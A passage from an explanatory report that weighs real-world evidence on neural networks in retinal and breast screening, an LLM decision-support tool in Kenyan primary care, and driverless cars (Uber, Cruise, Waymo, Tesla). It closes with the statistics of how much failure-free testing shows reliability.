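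*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had compared the network with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All of the images were gradable, meaning clear enough for somebody to judge. Using only gradable images is reasonable for such a comparison, but clinics also have to deal with patients whose photographs turn out badly.

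Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses began to use the network. They observed the work and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics, which are in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. They found that conditions at the clinics affected both the network's performance and the nurses' work. Photographs taken when a clinic was busy were sometimes too poor to grade, and the network had to fit into a routine the clinics had set up for other purposes.

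Poor photographs can undo much of a network's benefit, even if the network grades the others accurately. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and that the photographs of one in five patients, sick or healthy, can't be graded. If the network has a sensitivity of 95% on the rest, it finds 76 of the 100 patients with the disease, misses four and gives no result for the other 20. A test on gradable images would report only the 95%. Another 180 healthy people also get no result. If the clinic sends all 200 to a specialist, it uses up appointments that the network was supposed to save, and some patients may be unable to make the journey.

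A separate Thai study, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020, did include these patients. According to *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the network was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy among 7,651 patients who received their results in real time. The clinics referred 2,412 of them (31.5%), some for signs of disease and others for poor vision or an ungradable image. This is good evidence that the network can work in ordinary clinics. But a retinal specialist also checked every image as a safeguard, so the study shows only how safe the two were together. A country that adopted the network because it had too few specialists would probably not have one check every image.

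### A randomised trial of breast screening

The strongest favourable evidence comes from the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which tested a network within Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI.

In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the AI group, according to Lund University, the network first gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The network also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. With the other 10% read twice, 100 examinations need about 110 readings instead of 200, which fits the trial's reported 44% reduction in reading workload.

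The trial's researchers first analysed safety after about 80,000 women had taken part. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 6.1 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) then published the trial's detection results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the increase in cancers detected as 29%, without a significant rise in false positives.

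Finding more cancers at screening is not yet proof that the screening misses fewer. For that, the researchers had to wait for the interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published them in January 2026. With the detection figures added, the results are:

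| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed mainly to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a preset margin of 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI group passed because 1.18 is just below the limit of 1.20. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* announced that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which is a stronger claim than the trial supports. In groups of about 53,000 women, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. A gap of 11 could easily be chance,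 and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but about two thirds of it comes from extra cancers found at screening and only a third from fewer cancers missed. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group that is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, and for the standard group 5.0/(5.0 + 1.76), or about 74%. If AI had found the extra cancers but left the interval cancers at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

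Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. Finding them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to treatment without benefit, yet it raises sensitivity just as much as finding a dangerous tumour. The European panel thinks overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the extra cancers, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The interval cancer results are also encouraging. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer that were large or had spread into nearby tissue (38 against 48) and fewer outside the least aggressive type (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only. If the extra cancers were mostly dangerous ones caught early, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers in later years and eventually fewer deaths, but the trial has not yet shown either.

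Results from outside Sweden broadly agree with MASAI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups or the years may explain part of the gain.

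A hospital that buys a different network can't assume that it will match these results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of networks reading mammograms on their own and found an average AUROC of about 0.89. The result in a new setting would probably fall between 0.73, where few radiologists would want the network's help, and 0.96, where it could be an excellent reader. Neither the year of a study nor its design explained the spread. The reviewers recommend that each screening programme test a network on its own patients before use and keep monitoring it afterwards.

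### What a trial can measure

The answers in a stored test set come from past medical care, so they include its mistakes. Suppose a network marks a spot on a woman's scan that two radiologists passed over years ago. If nobody took a tissue sample and she moved away before a tumour became obvious, the test counts the mark as a false alarm, although it may have been right. In a trial, the radiologist can call the woman back and have a tissue sample taken to find out whether the spot is cancer.

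A trial also measures what the radiologist and the network achieve together. How much the network helps depends on how often the radiologist dismisses a correct mark or accepts a wrong one, which tests of the network alone cannot measure. MASAI also used mammograms as they came from the screening units, and it compared the AI group with similar women screened in the same places over the same months. Any change in the population or the equipment that affected the number of cancers found would have affected both groups.

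Even a large trial can't rule out a rare weakness like the ones in Go programs. Suppose the network caused radiologists to miss every case of a type of tumour that occurs in one woman in 10,000. That would have meant about five extra interval cancers among the 82 in MASAI's AI group, far too few to stand out. The trial shows that the method did well on average for Swedish women in 2021 and 2022, and its confidence intervals describe only the uncertainty in that average.

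### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Large language models, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text and answer in ordinary sentences. They can comment on a whole medical consultation instead of a single scan. Some of the best evidence on their use with real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most consultations there are with clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship.

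Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the electronic medical record. Whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow means something the clinician may want to look at. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge, but they can ignore the advice.

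Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. About 29% of their visits had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35% for clinicians without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with about 57%.

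Most of this benefit appeared only after Penda changed how its clinicians worked. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool, which could have been chance. Visits ended with an unresolved red alert about as often whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. The advice sometimes came too late, because the software was slow and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda's engineers made the software faster, and its managers coached clinicians to write notes during the visit and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% with the tool, while it stayed at 40% in the group that couldn't see the alerts.

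A young adult in the group without the tool came in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat and later died. The software, running silently, had produced several red alerts about the heart and lungs that no one could see. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died during the first month. The tool had recommended oxygen, but the alerts did not display reliably at that stage, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

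The study found no clear effect on patients' health. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for treatment elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

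A more independent trial followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. The results appeared in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

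The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each event without knowing which group the patient was in. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

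The raw figures slightly favour care without the tool, while the adjusted ones favour the tool. This is probably because the trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups ended up with quite different shares of each clinic's patients. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. Adjusting for this is sensible, but a result whose direction depends on the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

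The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, at mostly the same clinics. In that study, clinicians with AI Consult gradually made fewer mistakes even before it commented. If some of them worked without the tool in the trial, they may have kept that improvement, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. Incentives to follow the tool's advice might also have increased the benefit, but the trial added none. Neither point makes the result positive, but together they make it harder to say what the tool would do for clinicians who had never used it.

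The clinical notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI Consult. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a British research centre involved in the trial, leads with this finding. But the trial found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or in how they treated high blood pressure and malnutrition. Better notes may be a step towards better health, but on this evidence they can't be used as a measure of it.

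### Why advice is harder to score than a scan

AI Consult gives advice, which is harder to score than the eye-scan system's choice of one of four referrals or a judgment about whether a mammogram comes from a woman with cancer. The advice can be right about the diagnosis but wrong about the dose, or correct but useless because the clinic doesn't stock the drug. Two good doctors may also treat the same patient differently. Someone has to judge the advice, so the score depends partly on who judges it.

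Korom and colleagues measured how much it depends on the reader by having two physicians rate some of the visits. They used a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. It was 0.22 for whether a visit contained a treatment error. Since the raters found such an error in roughly half of the visits, this means two physicians agreed about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The raters had written examples, training by video call and regular office hours for questions.

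The raters didn't know who had used the tool, so random disagreement between them would affect both groups alike and make a real difference look smaller. A bias that favours one group is more worrying, and it could arise because the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician examined the patient properly but didn't write everything down, a rater could count that as an error. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the note-taking rather than the care.

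Using language models as raters could make that bias worse. When Korom and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, its ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, compared with 12.7% fewer in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest this may be because a language model had already helped shape the notes GPT-4.1 was rating. The clinicians may have learned to write notes that such a model would rate highly. But GPT-4.1's ratings matched those of individual physicians slightly more often than the physicians' ratings matched each other's, so it isn't clear whose were more accurate.

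Judgements of harm vary at least as much. Penda's own staff reviewed 100 cases from an early version of AI Consult in 2024 and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in Penda's 100 cases would have been about 3 in 10,000. Different ideas of what counts as harmful, or changes in the tool or its use between the two samples, are therefore more likely explanations than luck.

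Invented content, the most familiar fault of language models, was not the main problem. The panel found it in only 3.4% of the records, mostly as wrongly expanded abbreviations or wrong drug names. It judged that 99% of the advice followed local guidelines, but such advice can still be dangerous for a particular patient. Advice does harm only if somebody acts on it, and 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations ended up in the clinician's final notes. The tool also helped to remove a risk completely from the clinician's first notes in 118 cases. Without knowing how serious each case was, we can't work out the net benefit by subtracting 67 from 118.

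In the 2025 trial, reviewers assessed the advice from 1,000 red alerts and considered 4.2% of it at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the 1,000 cases. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision to follow it or not was justified in 28.4% of them, so clinicians were apparently ignoring a good deal of sound advice.

Researchers can avoid these disagreements by counting clear-cut events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, but these are rare in primary care. In the trial, 17 patients had such an event in the group without AI Consult and 14 in the group with it. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. A larger trial would also take longer, and language models change quickly. The trial tested GPT-4o as of May 2025,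 and by the time the results came out, OpenAI had released several newer models. A clinic that switches to one of them can't be sure that it gives the same advice, or makes the same mistakes, as the model in the trial.

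## What has the use of neural networks in road vehicles shown?

Driverless taxis that rely on neural networks seem to injure fewer people per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Most of the evidence comes from one company, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. But Waymo's cars have kept driving past stopped school buses and into road works even after the company tried to fix both problems. Other companies' failures did more harm. In 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian whom its sensors had detected more than five seconds earlier.

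### How an automated vehicle drives

An automated vehicle repeats four steps many times a second. It first perceives its surroundings with cameras and often radar and lidar, which measure distances with radio waves and laser light. Software uses this data to list nearby objects and classify each one, for instance as a car, pedestrian or cyclist. It then predicts where each object will go in the next few seconds, plans a path that avoids them all, and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor.

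Neural networks do most of the perception, because nobody can write down rules that pick out a pedestrian in every kind of clothing, light and weather. They are also common in prediction. Planning has traditionally relied more on hand-written rules, such as a limit on how hard the car may brake, although Tesla says that its software now uses a single network to turn camera images into driving commands. An error at one stage affects all the later ones. If the software classifies a pedestrian as a parked car, it will probably predict that she will stay still, and it may plan a path through the spot she is about to step into.

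A driver-assistance system steers and brakes, but a human driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. In a driverless car, the system has to handle its own failures and bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers call such a system Level 4 automation if it works only in certain places or conditions.

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, including the roads, area, speeds and weather. Uber's test cars could drive themselves only on routes that the company had mapped in detail, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, and not in heavy rain or snow. A company can narrow the domain when it finds a fault. After Waymo's software allowed cars to drive into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to a recall notice from the National Highway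 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was approaching at about 45 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed what the software did from the car's data:

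| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
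| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but that alone need not have stopped it from predicting her path. It predicted an object's path from the object's past positions and a typical goal, such as following the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so each change erased the record of Herzberg walking steadily across the road. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber had chosen to test on city streets at night.

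The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did not brake for one second, a delay that Uber had added because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Uber had designed it to brake hard after the delay only if it could still avoid the collision without exceeding its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the collision less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

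A rough calculation shows the effect of those choices. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. From 43 mph, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop at Uber's braking limit, but only about 21 metres at the 0.92 g that police thought it could achieve on that road. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but it would have been moving much more slowly.

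The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulated sensors worked perfectly.

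The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. But she had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and people find it hard to stay alert when they rarely have to intervene. Uber recorded its operators on video but rarely checked the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reported. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

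Only the unstable classification was probably a neural network's error. People at Uber had decided to discard the past positions, delay braking, switch off Volvo's system and rely on a single operator. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. That ranking is debatable, since Uber had made her the main safeguard in an emergency and then warned her far too late.

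Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Like the later AlphaGo's correct reply to Lee's move 78, this result covers only one known failure. Uber's change to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes is more convincing, because it should help with any moving object that the network has trouble classifying.

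### A failure after the first impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, throwing her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. The taxi drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath it, injuring her badly.

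Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Here it was dangerous, because the woman the car had hit was underneath it. A human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would probably guess that she was under the car. The software needed either to detect her there or to keep a record that she had been in front of the car a moment earlier.

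Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a collision. California had already suspended its driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had not at first told them about the dragging. The case also exposes a gap in testing, because developers can't find out what a car does after a crash if they end every simulation at the moment of impact.

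### School buses and road works

All American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a bus stopped this way. According to the NHTSA (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down its other side. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

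Waymo explained the cause in a filing with the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had not led them to pass stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus, so the car drove on to clear the way. The feature and the new predictions might each have looked fine when tested separately, because the error appeared only when they worked together.

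The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 police citations but no collisions connected with the fault.

The violations continued, and the Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to stay off its roads while children were getting on and off buses, but the company refused.

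On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, and its software queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, so human drivers are a low standard here. The violation was caused by a human check that was meant to make the car safer, after the software had already stopped it.

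In November 2026, the NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was in every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were on summer holiday for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it.

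Waymo had similar trouble with road works. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) because they could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. It kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy and resumed freeway service later that year. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

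Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other cities too. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. Three of its cars entered the same closure, which is a reason not to treat a fleet's errors as independent. The cars ran the same family of software and met the same unusual road layout, whereas three human drivers might well have made three different decisions.

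### Tesla's warnings to drivers

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name, so the driver has to catch its mistakes. This is easier if the software warns the driver when its cameras don't have a clear view. The NHTSA began investigating these warnings in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility.

Tesla began removing radar from its driving system in 2021 and came to rely entirely on cameras. It added software meant to detect when conditions such as glare or dust degrade the picture, and to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla concluded that an updated version of the warning software might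 have made a difference in three of the nine. The company's records also include further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

This fault is particularly serious because the driving software and the warning can fail for the same reason. If glare hides the car ahead and the software doesn't recognise the glare, it neither brakes nor warns the driver. In game four, AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning failed as a warning for much the same reason.

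Nine crashes among 2.4 million vehicles don't show how often FSD fails in poor visibility, and the true number may be higher. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data kept it from identifying all crashes with FSD in a uniform way, and the investigators think this may have led to under-reporting. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step required before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Chakraborty (2026) in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The agency has not found that the vehicles are defective. A separate investigation concerns reports that cars using FSD have run red lights, according to CBT News.

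Tesla says that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Markey called the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading, citing a Reuters investigation. Drivers prevent some of the crashes that FSD would otherwise cause, so even a careful count of crashes couldn't show how safe the cars would be with nobody watching.

### Evidence that driverless cars prevent injuries

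Waymo's crash record is stronger evidence, because there is no driver in the car to correct the software. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers every mile that Waymo's cars drove without anyone behind the wheel up to the end of January 2025. The researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, but they took the crash data from reports that companies must file with the NHTSA. They compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas.

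| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the eleven types of crash studied. The interval for serious injuries is wide because the estimate rests on very few crashes, but even its lower end would be a large improvement.

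Waymo's newer figures are similar, but they are the company's own. In late 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. NPR noted that analyses by technology journalists supported the broader claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. By November 2026 the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

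### Disputes over the comparison

Any such percentage depends on which human drivers the researchers use for comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many who drive old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car with automatic braking would crash less often, so Waymo's advantage over that driver would be smaller. The average driver is a reasonable benchmark for judging whether a city's roads become safer when Waymo's cars replace ordinary traffic, but too low a benchmark for a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful professional driver.

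Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a benchmark that included them would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where Waymo drove. Kusano and colleagues therefore used a benchmark for similar roads, but their result doesn't measure Waymo's safety on freeways, where the construction-zone errors happened.

Human drivers' crashes are also harder to count. Driverless-car companies have to report even minor collisions, while the police never hear about many crashes between human drivers. The NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Suppose the police record 3.0 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and driverless cars have 0.9, a reduction of 70%. If the 3.0 is only 68% of the true number, the human rate is about 4.4 and the reduction is about 80%. Most of the reduction in this example therefore doesn't depend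 on correcting for unreported crashes.

Driverless taxis also spend part of their time empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. This lowers their injury rate without making them better at driving. But empty trips can't easily explain the lower rate of injuries to pedestrians, who are just as vulnerable when the taxi is empty.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. If its cars were exactly as deadly as average traffic, there would still have been about a 30% chance of no deaths over that distance. Even over three times that distance, the expected number of deaths would be fewer than four. Rarer outcomes require more miles to demonstrate safety, so crashes with minor injuries allow a comparison much sooner than deaths do.

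These figures don't include the school-bus violations, because none involved a collision. When asked about the violations, Waymo cited its overall safety record, but that record can't show how its cars behave around school buses.

### How medicine and driving differ

In a hospital, a person can check a neural network's output before it affects the patient, at least when the case isn't urgent. A radiologist who doubts a network's reading of a mammogram, for example, can look again or ask a colleague, and the clinic can call the woman back the following week. A driverless car has to detect and handle most emergencies itself, because there is often no time for a person to step in. In January 2026, a student in Santa Monica ran out between two cars in front of a Waymo, which braked from 17 mph but still hit her, causing minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting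 pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). No remote assistant could have helped in the moment before impact. Developers therefore need to test a car's emergency responses before it goes on the road.

The people at risk are also different. A patient may benefit from having a neural network process their scan, and can often ask for a doctor's opinion instead. Herzberg had nothing to gain from Uber's test, and nobody had asked her or the schoolchildren in Austin whether they accepted the risk. If a system protected passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk, an average injury rate across everyone could hide this. Waymo's figures for pedestrians are good, but this possibility is a reason to report injuries separately for people inside and outside the car.

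A crash is usually obvious at once, and investigators can use the car's recordings to reconstruct it to a fraction of a second. A missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or two. A driving error that hurts nobody can also go unnoticed, but the bus in Austin carried cameras to catch vehicles that passed its stop arm. In medicine, somebody has to look for unnoticed errors by following up patients or having a second doctor read a sample of the scans.

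A fault in a driving network can affect every car that runs it, whereas one driver's bad habit affects only people nearby. Waymo's August release went to thousands of cars, and FSD runs on millions of Teslas. Medical networks have often spread more slowly, because hospitals buy different products and may need to retrain them for their own scanners. This could change as screening programmes adopt a single network for a whole country, or as clinics rely on the same few language models.

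A shared version also lets a developer correct an error everywhere at once, but only after somebody has found it. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known school-bus incident to install its first fix in every car. In eight weeks, a national screening programme that reads a million mammograms a year would use a faulty version on about 150,000 women, probably before the first missed cancer caused any symptoms.

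## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough?

If a system has to fail less than once in 1,000 uses, about 3,000 uses without a failure are good evidence that it does. Aviation authorities want the most critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. Equally good evidence of that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The testing needed for driving falls between these two. A fleet of test cars can soon cover enough miles to show how often it injures people, but showing how often it kills them could take from a decade to several centuries.

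### A run without failures

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and the uses are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The system gets through one use with probability 1 − *p* and through *n* uses in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

At a failure rate of 1 in 100, a system gets through 100 uses without failing 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that the rate is any lower. It gets through 300 only about 5% of the time. By convention, testers exclude a failure rate at 95% confidence if a system with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so well. For a run without failures, this means

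(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *n* has to be about 3/*p*. If the system fails once during the test, the testers need about 4.7/*p* uses to rule out the same failure rate, and if it fails twice, they need about 6.3/*p*.

In its first two matches against professionals, AlphaGo played ten formal games, five against Fan Hui and five against Lee Sedol, and lost one. The highest loss rate that this record leaves open is the *p* for which one loss or none in ten games has a probability of 5%:

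(1 − *p*)^10 + 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9 = 0.05.

The upper limit on the loss rate is about 39%, so the ten games don't rule out a rate above one in three. Even that figure pools games played by two versions of the program against two very different opponents. For the five games in Seoul alone, the upper limit is 66%.

Medical tests have the same problem. If a network finds 90 of 100 diseased eyes, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 82% to 95%. At the lower end, the network misses more than three times as many diseased eyes as at the upper end. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side would take about 3,500 diseased eyes. If one eye in ten is diseased, the researchers would have to photograph about 35,000 eyes. The evidence on rare forms of the disease is weaker still. If five of the 100 eyes have a rare form and the network finds all five,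 it could still be missing up to 45% of such cases.

### Miles and flying hours

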